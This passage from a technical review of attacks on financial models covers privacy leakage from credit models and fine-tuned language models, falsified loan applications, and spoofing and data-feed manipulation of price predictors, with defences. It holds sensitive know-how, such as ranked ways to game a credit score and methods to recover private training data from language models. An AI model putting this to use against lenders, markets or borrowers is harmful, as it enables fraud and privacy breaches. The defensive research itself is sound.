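A bank might fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on its customers' records. *Tab-MIA* (2025) tested membership inference on language models fine-tuned on tables, and the AUC approached 0.90 in some cases after only three passes through the data. Records are also at risk without fine-tuning. When Wahdany and colleagues gave two language models the German loan records as examples in text form, an attack using false copies reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.74, compared with 0.88 for TabPFN.

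Language models can also repeat training text word for word. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) planted a sentence in the fine-tuning data and then prompted the model with its opening words. A model fully fine-tuned without privacy protection could reproduce the whole sentence. However, the planted text made up 0.25% of the data, far more than one customer's record would at a large bank.

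Information that a model no longer gives when asked directly may still be recoverable. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent candidate answers, kept those the target model rated as highly probable, and fine-tuned the target on them. This raised the recovery of private associations by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models, without any of the original training data. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, so a bank that lets contractors customise its model takes on this risk. None of these experiments attacked a language model that a bank had trained on its own customers' records.

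### Filling in a missing field

The lender in the first section calculates a risk score of 3 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.5 × (missed payments) − 0.2 × (years in job) and refuses anyone above 1.00. Suppose a landlord knows that an applicant owes $12,000, earns $30,000 and has been in her job for three years. With no missed payments she would score 0.60 and pass, but with one she would score 1.10 and fail. If the landlord learns that the lender refused her, he can infer that she has missed at least one payment. If he also sees her score of 1.10, he can tell that she missed exactly one.

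*Robust Privacy* (2026) describes this method for an attacker who sees only the model's decisions. The attacker tries each possible value of the missing field and compares the resulting decisions with the real one. The attacker in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) also sees confidence scores and targets the groups on which the attack works best. Both attackers need the applicant's other fields, which few people besides a partner, an employer or a data broker would have. But the applicant's data need not have been used in training, so even a model that has memorised nothing can reveal the missing field.

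Removing a sensitive field from the model may not keep it private. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers could still infer a removed field from feature-importance explanations because other fields were correlated with it.

A detailed explanation can reveal several fields at once. Some software reports Shapley values, which measure how much each field raised or lowered the score. In a simple linear model, a field's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the weight on debt is 3 and the average debt is 30% of income. If the report shows that debt added 0.30 to the score, the applicant's debt is 40% of income. An attacker could get the weight by copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues cite work that rebuilt inputs exactly from the Shapley values of linear models, and another study that estimated inputs on Google,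 Microsoft and IBM services. The attacker still has to obtain the applicant's report, for example from a hacked mailbox, so lenders should protect these reports as carefully as the applications.

### When the explanation is a real customer

To explain a refusal, some software searches past records for the most similar person whom the model would accept. This is fast and gives realistic advice, but *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) showed that it can disclose that person's data. *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) gives an invented example. Lisa is 21, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The lender refuses her and tells her that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Only one woman in the data is 24 and lives in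 Antwerp. If Lisa knows that this is Fiona, she learns that Fiona earns $60,000. Lisa, who is single, can also infer that Fiona is single, because the explanation didn't suggest changing her relationship status.

In the German loan data, 83.7% of people had a unique combination of the fields that Goethals treated as public. The share would probably be lower at a real lender, because those fields included housing, property and employment, which a stranger may not know, and someone who is unique among 1,000 borrowers may not be unique among a million. In a census data set of 48,842 people with five public fields, only 3.17% were unique.

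Goethals proposes blurring the public fields until at least k people fit the description, a property called k-anonymity. Lisa would be told "aged 24 to 27" instead of 24, which fits three women in the data. But the model would refuse some people in that range, so the advice may be wrong. With k = 10 on the German data, the blurred values covered 21% of each public field's range on average, and 98.5% of the combinations tested still led to approval. Blurring tends to make explanations worse for minority groups because the data contain fewer people similar to them. The private fields also stay exact, so Lisa would still learn that one of three women earns $60,000.

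Explanation software that invents a similar applicant avoids most of this risk. Babaei and colleagues tested two such methods on the credit-line data and found essentially no explanations that matched a training record.

### Harm and legal consequences

For most credit models, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals only that they once borrowed from the lender. But lenders also train models on borrowers who defaulted, to estimate how much of a debt they will recover. People in that data have had serious debt trouble. If this were exposed, they could lose a tenancy or a job, or fraudsters selling fake debt relief could target them. To infer whether someone is in the data, an attacker would still need to know or guess much of that person's record, perhaps including how much the lender recovered.

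Under European law, a model that leaks personal data may itself count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. It listed membership and attribute inference among the attacks to test for. It set no numerical limit, so it's unclear whether an attack that flags 4.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate would be too much.

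If a model fails this test, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model as well as to the data used to train it. The lender then needs a legal basis to keep the model or pass it to a vendor, and must secure it. The lender must normally report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model built on unlawfully processed data.

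American rules apply less clearly. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank lenders to protect customer information and to report incidents in which someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 people without authorisation. Inferring a fact from a model's answers may not count as acquiring it. No regulator in Europe or the US seems to have publicly penalised a lender because its credit model leaked training data in this way.

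### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. A training method M has this property if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Leaving δ aside, what the model reveals can multiply an attacker's odds that someone was in the data by at most e^ε. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives the example of ε = 0.05, where this factor is about 1.05. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a 1% suspicion can rise to at most 2.7%. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, and the same suspicion could in theory rise to 99.6%.

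*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes choosing ε by first deciding how likely an attacker can be to learn something sensitive. By that reasoning, a lender willing to let an attacker's suspicion about a borrower rise from 1% to 5% could set ε at about 1.65.

Researchers disagree about large values of ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from the method's developers that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that privacy is hard to quantify by any method, and that focusing too much on particular values discourages people from using the protection at all. The German loan data give the second view some support, because Wahdany and colleagues' defence reduced their attack to nearly the level of guessing at both ε = 1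 and ε = 10. But that was only one known attack, and at ε = 10 the mathematics offers little assurance against a better one.

Their defence divides the real records among several copies of the model, which vote on invented applications. Random noise is added to the votes, and the invented applications then replace the real ones as training examples. Each borrower can influence only one vote. On the German data, the unprotected model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad borrowers) of 67.2%, where guessing gives 50%. With the defence, this fell to 56.5% at best with ε = 10, the weaker protection, and to 54.3% with ε = 1. Even the weaker protection removed more than 60% of the model's advantage over guessing, a loss few lenders would accept.

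The loss in performance can be much smaller with more data, because the same noise has less effect. With ε = 10, the defence barely lowered the score on the 48,842 census records, where the task was to predict income. On the bank-marketing data, which is nearly as large, the score still fell from 74.5% to 63.8% at best.

Akkinepally and Sharma (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model*, found that private models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on about 39,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club. The private models' predictions of total losses were off by 19.4% on average, compared with 17.2% for ordinary models, though the private models did better in three of eight runs. But Akkinepally and Sharma tested the models on the same loans used for training and did not report ε, so it's impossible to tell how much privacy the models provided in return for the lost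 accuracy.

Differential privacy protects people whose data was used to train the model. It would not help a loan applicant whose landlord worked out that she had missed a payment, because her data was not used in training. Her protection depends on the lender keeping its decision, her score and the explanation confidential.

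## Falsifying applications to change a credit model's decision

A loan application is harder to alter than a photograph, which is still a valid image after a few pixels change. Many changes to an application are impossible or make it contradict itself. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) distinguish four types of constraint in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*. An applicant cannot change some fields, such as a past bankruptcy. Some values must stay within a range, and some must be of a certain type, such as a whole number or an item from a list. Fields must also be consistent with each other, so nobody can have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

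The monthly instalment, I, depends on three other fields, the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T ÷ ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332 a month over three years, or $222 over five. An attacker who discovers that low instalments improve the model's score can't enter $222 and keep the three-year term. The lender's software would either calculate the instalment itself or reject the application as inconsistent before the model scored it. If the lender asks for payslips, a false income also has to match them.

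### The cheapest change that works

Let x be the true application and δ the changes to it. The attacker wants to

minimise cost(δ), subject to score(x + δ) ≤ cut-off and x + δ breaking no constraint.

Falsifying an application involves spending money and risking getting caught. The applicant from the earlier example owes $12,000, earns $30,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for three years. She scores 1.10, and the lender refuses anyone above 1.00. Suppose the lender gets debt figures from the credit bureau, checks income in 40% of applications and employment dates in 5%. Getting caught lying would be as bad for her as losing $2,000.

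| Change | New score | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| State an income of $33,000 | 0.99 | 40% × $2,000 = $800 |
| State four years in the job | 0.90 | 5% × $2,000 = $100 |
| Remove the missed payment | 0.60 | Impossible, because the bureau supplies it |
| Pay $1,000 off a card with a relative's money, and repay the relative later | 1.00 | Perhaps $20 for the favour |
| Pay $1,000 off a card from savings | 1.00 | $1,000 less in savings, but $1,000 less debt |

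An applicant can lie about her job more easily than about her income, but only because the lender seldom checks the job. Using a loan from a relative is easier still, because it doesn't appear in the credit bureau's records. If the form doesn't ask about private loans, she has said nothing false.

### The Lending Club benchmark

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on about 396,000 Lending Club loans, roughly a fifth of which ended in default. The models were a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, adapted here to tables. The attacks could alter only fields that the researchers thought an applicant could influence: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, the share of the card limit in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode.

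Three of the four attacks are white-box and use the model's gradient, which gives the change in predicted risk for a small change in each field. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the fields once, by a tenth of their range, in the direction that lowers predicted risk. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the gradient each time. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, sets some fields to their minimum or maximum without using the model, so it resembles bad data more than deliberate falsification.

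The researchers also tried mixed training, in which a fifth of the training examples were applications altered by a mix of the attacks. In the table, the first figure is accuracy and the figure in brackets is the share of defaulters that the model identified. The results for FGSM were almost the same as those for PGD.

| Model and training | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
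| Logistic, ordinary | 82.3% (75.8%) | 80.1% (65.0%) | 78.4% (56.2%) | 79.3% (73.7%) |
| Logistic, mixed | 82.0% (74.6%) | 83.7% (83.4%) | 82.3% (75.9%) | 79.1% (72.2%) |
| Neural network, ordinary | 81.5% (77.3%) | 80.0% (69.7%) | 81.0% (75.1%) | 78.6% (74.8%) |
| Neural network, mixed | 83.4% (71.9%) | 84.3% (76.5%) | 83.1% (70.5%) | 80.7% (69.6%) |
| Transformer, ordinary | 82.4% (75.9%) | 80.4% (65.6%) | 77.4% (50.5%) | 79.5% (73.9%) |
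| Transformer, mixed | 82.5% (75.0%) | 86.5% (95.4%) | 82.6% (75.6%) | 79.9% (72.8%) |

Accuracy understates the attacks' effect because about 80% of the borrowers repaid. DeepFool lowered the transformer's accuracy by only five percentage points, but the share of defaulters the model missed rose from a quarter to half.

The results of mixed training seem to overstate how well it protects the model. Under PGD, the transformer identified 95.4% of defaulters, many more than without an attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. An applicant who overstated their income by just enough to pass would not produce this pattern.

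The logistic model also identified more defaulters under PGD than without it. An attack calculated from the model's own weights could not have caused this, because in a linear model such a step always lowers the predicted risk. The altered test applications must therefore have come from a different model, probably the one with ordinary training. If so, the benchmark tests mixed training against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but not against one who prepares a new attack on the retrained model.

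The size of the changes is also hard to interpret. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values, but even if the range ended at $1 million, a change of a tenth of the range would be $100,000, more than the average borrower's income of $74,203. The models were also surprisingly good at telling defaulters from other borrowers, with an AUC of about 0.90, compared with about 0.72 for the Lending Club models of Simonetto and colleagues. A field in this version of the data may contain information about outcomes that a lender could not have known in advance.

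### Attacks that respect the constraints

An attack designed for images can seem to work on loan data while producing applications that nobody could submit. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tried one such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), on 4,000 Lending Club applications that a neural network had rejected. Their version of the data had 19 fields that an applicant could not change and 10 relations between fields that had to hold, including the instalment formula. PGD reversed 22.2% of the decisions, but every altered application broke a constraint, so its real success rate was zero. When the researchers used a mathematical solver to repair the applications, the network rejected them again.

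They then added a penalty for broken constraints to the quantity that PGD optimises, and 9.9% of applications succeeded. A far more successful search, modelled on evolution, starts with copies of the true application, combines them and changes them at random. It then keeps the versions that do best on low predicted risk, closeness to the true application, and agreement with the constraints. This reversed 97.5% of the neural network's rejections and 41.5% of a random forest's, without breaking any constraints.

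A lender that had tested its network only with ordinary PGD would therefore have thought it safe. *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same problem on a real credit-scoring system. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models, found that among models with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks had no relation to resistance to constrained ones, so an attack that ignores constraints isn't even a rough guide to which of those models is safer.

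### Tree ensembles

Many credit models are tree ensembles, such as random forests or XGBoost, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree ensemble's output changes only when a field crosses a threshold, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow and has to search for values that change the decision.

The 2021 results suggested that this makes forests fairly resistant, but newer results are less reassuring. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) measured the share of bad Lending Club loans that each model caught. A constrained attack reduced it from 67.9% to 10.3% for XGBoost and from 64.6% to 27.5% for a random forest. But the forest caught only 6.5% when given applications altered to fool a neural network called VIME. Much of its apparent strength in the direct test therefore came from the weakness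 of the attack's search. An attacker can use a neural network's gradients to prepare applications that also fool tree models, but success depends on the network chosen. The forest still caught 55.4% of bad loans when the applications were prepared on another network, STG.

The same study tested TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They caught about 60% of bad loans before the attack and about 10% afterwards.

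A tree ensemble can also reverse its decision when one field increases slightly, then reverse it back when that field increases slightly more. A lender with such a model might refuse an applicant who earns $30,000, accept her at $30,050 and refuse her again at $30,100. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports such glitches in almost every model examined.

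Some falsified applications could get through by luck. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an optimised attack on XGBoost with random changes of the same maximum size, using records of network traffic rather than loans. At the largest size, the attack fooled the model 64.7% of the time and random changes 26.1%. Studies of credit models should report the same comparison so that readers can tell how much of the success rate depends on the attacker's skill.

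### Lies, gaming and real improvement

The applicant in the example could pass by lying about how long she has been in her job. She could also borrow from a relative to pay down her card, which is gaming, because it changes the model's inputs without a false statement and without affecting her ability to repay. Or she could pay down the card from savings, which makes her a safer borrower, at least if she doesn't run the card up again. The model gives her the same score whether she uses the loan or her savings, because the bureau reports a debt of $11,000 in both cases.

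Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. People respond to a model by changing the inputs it uses, so the patterns it learned from past borrowers stop holding. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers with at least five years in their jobs, of whom 4% default, and 1,000 with less, of whom 12% default. If half of the second group falsely claim five years, the group reporting five years has 1,500 members and 100 defaults, a rate of 6.7%. If everyone in the second group did this, the rate would be 8%, the same as for all borrowers together, and the reported job length would no longer help the lender predict who will default.

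The lender can retrain the model, which will then give less weight to years in the job. This corrects the average prediction but makes honest long-serving employees pay more for their loans. Real improvement in borrowers' finances doesn't harm honest applicants in this way, because the borrower's risk falls along with the prediction. The lender can encourage such improvement by choosing inputs that are hard to manipulate. Someone can easily borrow $1,000 from a relative to reduce a card balance for a month, but lowering the average balance over a year by the same amount would take much longer.

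Bank employees can game a model too, and there is better evidence of this than of applicants using adversarial attacks. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a lender that based its decisions entirely on recorded data. Loan officers who earned more for making more loans increasingly entered an application several times until it passed the cut-off. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), analyzed nearly 250,000 applications and found that manipulation was widespread.

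A model can also lose its predictive power without any false data. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes an experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers according to how much they lent. The default rate on their loans rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no different on paper, and the bank's default model stopped predicting who would default. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute this to officers overlooking unfavourable information that wasn't recorded.

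### How realistic the attacks are

The benchmarks give the attacker more freedom than most applicants have. Niewzwaag and colleagues allowed changes to card balances and the share of the credit limit in use, but lenders normally get these figures from a credit bureau. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks don't fully account for verification or borrowers' incentives. For their main results, Djilani and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model.

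The number of trials needed is another obstacle. The evolutionary search in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* runs for 100 generations with 100 new applications in each, or about 10,000 calls to the model for one loan. It also needs the predicted probability from each call. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the decisions. It changes the most influential fields until the decision flips, then moves them back as close to their true values as it can without reversing the flip. The paper reports success rates above 90% with few queries, including against language models that classify the records. But the attack ranks the fields by their Shapley values, which the attacker would have to get from explanations or calculate on a copy of the model.

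An ordinary applicant gets one decision per application, so they would have to run the search on a surrogate model. The search is much easier for loan officers who can re-enter an application, as in Berg and colleagues' study.

However, the benchmarks restrict the attacker too much by limiting how far a false application can differ from the true one. This limit comes from attacks on images, where a person might notice a large change. A lender never sees the true application, so it can only judge whether the false one is plausible and matches any documents. For a single loan, ordinary fraud is therefore probably easier than an adversarial attack. Someone who never intends to repay can claim a comfortable income, with forged payslips if necessary, or apply in the name of a person with a good credit record, all without knowing anything about the model. Finding the smallest change that gets an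 application approved is more useful to someone like a dishonest broker, who sends many applications to the same lender and wants each to contain as few checkable lies as possible.

### Defences

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, works very well for some models and ruins others. The table gives the share of bad Lending Club loans that five neural networks caught in *TabularBench*. In these tests, the attacker has full access to the retrained network.

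| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two networks became highly resistant, but VIME barely improved. STG and TabNet collapsed during training and approved most or all bad loans even without an attack. The measure also excludes good borrowers, so a model that refused everyone would score 100%. A lender would need to check how many creditworthy applicants a retrained model rejects.

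In the 2021 study, adversarial training cut the success rate of the evolutionary search against the random forest from 41.5% to 3.9%. The researchers also added fields to the model that record whether exactly one of two existing fields is above average, which gives an attacker more relations to keep consistent. With both defences, the success rate fell to 0.8%. The neural network gained much less, and 77.4% of attacks on it still succeeded.

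The examples used for training don't have to be valid applications. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, training on examples that ignored the constraints raised the share of bad loans that RLN caught under attack from 0.1% to 66.1%. So a lender can train on examples that are easy to generate, but must test with realistic ones. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), which has an author from Royal Bank of Canada, proposes including such tests when validating credit scorecards.

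Another option is a monotonic model, in which an improvement in a field never raises the predicted risk. If it accepts an applicant at $30,050, it also accepts her at $30,100. Chandra and colleagues point out that monotonic models have no glitches, so an attacker can't exploit tiny, meaningless changes and has to claim something that would make a borrower safer if it were true. But the scorecard in the example is monotonic, and both lies still worked. In some fields, neither a higher nor a lower value is always an improvement. For example, having no credit accounts may mean that a borrower is untested, while having 20 may be a sign of trouble.

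Lenders that keep a more flexible model can change one field and check whether the score moves as expected, as *Metamorphic Testing and exploration for Machine Learning credit score models* does. Such tests can miss narrow glitches. Chandra and colleagues' software searches the whole model for them, and in most cases could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

The lender can catch false claims directly by verifying them, and it doesn't have to check every field. It can recalculate the score with a cautious value for each unverified field and check only the fields that would change the decision. The applicant scores 0.90 if she has been in her job for four years, as she claims, but would score 1.30 with two years, so it is worth calling her employer. If a call costs $20 and a default costs the lender $6,000, the calls pay for themselves if they prevent at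 least one default in every 300.

The check has to use evidence that doesn't come from the applicant, since forged payslips will match a false income. Stricter checks burden honest people whose income is hard to document, such as the self-employed. They also wouldn't reveal the relative's loan, because the bureau's figure of $11,000 is correct. To detect the loan, the lender would have to ask about private loans or look at how her card balance changed over the previous year.

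## Misleading price-prediction models with orders and altered market data

A trading firm cannot check whether other traders intend to go through with their orders in the way a lender can check an applicant's job by phoning the employer. In tests mostly run on recorded data, researchers have made price-prediction models forecast wrongly by placing orders and by altering the data feed. There is much less evidence that an attacker would make money this way.

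### Spoofing

Traders faked supply and demand long before anyone attacked machine-learning models. In the first section's order book, for example, the best buy price is $10.00 and the best sell price is $10.01. A trader who wants to sell 300 shares posts an order to buy 5,000 at $9.98. Others see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids to $10.02. The trader sells them the 300 shares, earning $6 more than at $10.00, and cancels the large order. That order carried little risk, because sellers would have traded first with the buyers at $10.00 and $9.99.

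In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures markets, and authorities can pursue it in share markets under older, broader bans on manipulation. Intent to cancel is hard to prove because traders constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in the price. Using software to compute misleading orders is still spoofing if the attacker means to cancel them, but Goldblum and colleagues warn that regulators may find such orders harder to detect than hand-made ones.

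A model can also react to a fake order differently from a person. The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked take in the size-weighted average price from the first section, A = Σ pᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the number of shares at price pᵢ and the sums cover the ten best prices on each side. Adding s shares at price p to a book of N shares changes the average by

s(p − A) ÷ (N + s)

The fake order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.98 lowers the average from $10.0037 to $9.9898, even though a person would see it as a sign of demand. Whether the model then forecasts a rise or a fall depends on what followed such dips in its training data. The average is easy to manipulate because an order moves it most when its price is far from the average, and such orders are the least likely to trade.

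### Orders computed to fool a model

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with 16 days for training and four for testing. They calculated the average price every hundredth of a second, and each model used 60 seconds of these averages to forecast the price ten seconds later. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a feedforward neural network, and an LSTM, which processes the averages in sequence.

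The attacker can add whole numbers of shares at the ten best prices on each side of the order book but can't remove other people's orders. To choose the orders, the attacker's software needs to calculate how each one would affect the forecast. The researchers therefore built a differentiable simulation of the order book, which lets the software work backwards from the forecast to find which orders to enlarge. An order stays in every later snapshot until a trade takes place at its price, when the simulation treats it as filled. The software stops when the forecast becomes wrong or the orders would cost more than $100,000 if they all traded.

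The table shows how often each model was right. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The random orders totaled more than $2 million per attack. The last column gives the average value of the computed orders in successful attacks.

| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Computed orders | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, feedforward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
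| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| GE, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| GE, feedforward | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| GE, LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feedforward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

For Ford stock, the computed orders reversed 80% of the feedforward network's correct forecasts while making up only 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and it had about a fifth of the trading volume. Each extra share therefore moved the average further, which made fine adjustments impossible.

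The average attack cost less than $1, because the orders rarely traded and gains on those that did roughly cancelled out losses. This average excludes fees, and a single attack could lose much more. If a $24,055 order for Ford shares (about 2,700 shares at $9 each) traded in full and the price then fell by 0.5%, the attacker would lose about $120.

Goldblum and colleagues say that nobody could carry out this version. The attacker would have to know the model's internals, the right answer, and the whole minute of market data before placing the first order. They therefore also computed universal perturbations, which are fixed sequences of orders prepared on past data, and tested them on new Ford data and on models other than the one used to prepare them. They counted only cases in which the victim model's forecast before the attack was correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted.

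| Victim | Orders prepared on the linear model | Orders prepared on the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feedforward | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The LSTM was the hardest of the Ford models to attack directly but the easiest to fool with orders prepared on another model. As with the random forest in the previous section, much of its apparent resistance to direct attacks probably came from the attacker's weak search, in this case because the LSTM's gradients were a poor guide.

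The success rates also cover only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the attacker's target. The Ford models were right about 36% of the time, and roughly two-thirds of those correct forecasts would have differed from the target, so a 40% success rate amounts to about a tenth of all forecasts. The orders probably changed some wrong forecasts too, but the paper doesn't count them. It also doesn't report how often random orders would have produced the same forecasts.

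The attacked models' low accuracy also matters, because a model that is right 36% of the time often gives rises, falls and level prices nearly equal probabilities. A small change to its input can then change its prediction. Real execution rules might trade only on strong forecasts, and Goldblum and colleagues did not test whether their orders could reverse those.

Nehemya and colleagues object that a busy order book may change completely before an attacker has placed the orders, which would limit the method to stocks that trade little. But Nvidia, the least traded of the three stocks in the experiments, was the hardest to attack. Together, these points leave a narrow range of suitable targets, such as cheap shares with many standing orders that change slowly.

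### From a wrong forecast to a profit

An attacker profits from a wrong forecast only when the victim trades on it and moves the price in favour of a position the attacker already holds. The attacker must then close that position without pushing the price back. Goldblum and colleagues tested only the effect on forecasts. They could not have tested much more with recorded data, because the other traders' actions were recorded in 2019 and do not change in response to the attacker.

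*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) tests an attack in a simulated market. Each of the 40 investors either always buys or always sells, and one market maker offers to do both, adjusting its prices when buy and sell orders are out of balance. The attacker can't see the market maker's rules, so it trains a surrogate model to predict the next price move from the order book, then places small orders that would fool that model. Over a million rounds of trading, the market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level. It fell to 71% when another trader placed the same kind of small orders at random, so most of the drop came from the extra orders themselves and not from the attacker's calculations. The attacker also lost money on average, while the simulated investors did better than before.

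Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, found profitable strategies, but only against a learned simulator, a neural network trained on real orders to generate the next order from the current state of the book. The simulator therefore reacts to whoever trades with it. One strategy kept large buy orders just below the best price. The network responded to the apparent demand with orders that raised the price, and the strategy sold its shares at a profit. A similar strategy that raised the price by actually buying shares lost its gains when it sold them.

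Coletta and colleagues stress that this was not spoofing, because their orders had a good chance of trading and often did. They also trained a trading program by trial and error in the simulator, and it learned a version of the same trick. One network generates everyone else's orders there, so fooling it moves the whole market, whereas other traders in a real market would sell into an unjustified rise. The more immediate danger is to firms that train their own models in such simulators, since the models may learn to exploit the simulator and then lose money in the real market.

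An attacker must buy and sell real shares to move traded prices. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) treats this manipulation as a search for a small price change, measured relative to the stock's price. The size of the change measures how visible the attack is, but the attack's cost depends on how many shares the attacker must trade to produce that change.

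*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) includes this cost. In its simulated market, a neural network learned to buy shares for about 26 days, push up the price for 38, and sell over the next 130. All 20 test runs were profitable, but the average return was 37.7% over 2,000 trading days (about eight years), or only about 4% a year. According to the paper, these cycles depend on price impact that grows with the square root of the amount traded.

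### Altering the data feed

Someone who controls a data feed can change prices without trading at them. Nehemya and colleagues prepared one fixed set of changes, v, for a model f that takes in 25 minutes of prices, x. The attacker wants to

choose v to maximise the share of x for which f(x + v) = "up", subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

where ‖v‖ is the overall size of the changes and ε is a limit meant to keep them looking like ordinary errors. The software goes through past examples in batches. Whenever v fails on too many examples in a batch, it adds the smallest correction that would work, then shrinks the result if it exceeds the limit.

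The researchers prepared the changes using 120 examples from three days in January 2018 and tested them on the following six weeks. The changes averaged roughly 0.02% of the stock's price. In the main test, on Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple, the models forecast a rise more than 92% of the time on average. The attack was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February, when the market fell sharply. A second test used 15 stocks in three price groups.

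| Average share price | Average change | "Up" forecasts under attack | Forecasts changed by the attack | Forecasts changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | $0.152 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The paper defines the last two columns as the share of forecasts that were wrong. That can't be right for the random noise, because models that are about 67% accurate are wrong a third of the time even without noise. The figures make sense if they are the share of forecasts that changed. On that reading, the attack changed about four forecasts in ten. This is less than a 92% success rate suggests because many forecasts were already "up".

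Random noise of the same size as the attack changed about one forecast in six. Switches to "up" and "down" largely cancelled out, so the share of "up" forecasts changed by no more than two percentage points. Nehemya and colleagues take this small change as evidence that noise hardly affects the models. The attack is clearly better than noise at pushing forecasts in one direction, but the models were fragile enough for ordinary data errors to cause many wrong trades.

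The changes look larger when compared with the price movements the model uses. If a $141 stock typically moves by 0.1% in five minutes, or 14 cents, a change of 3.6 cents is about a quarter of that. It is also several times the smallest possible price move for such a share, one cent. A firm that compared the prices of its own trades with those in its data feed might notice the difference.

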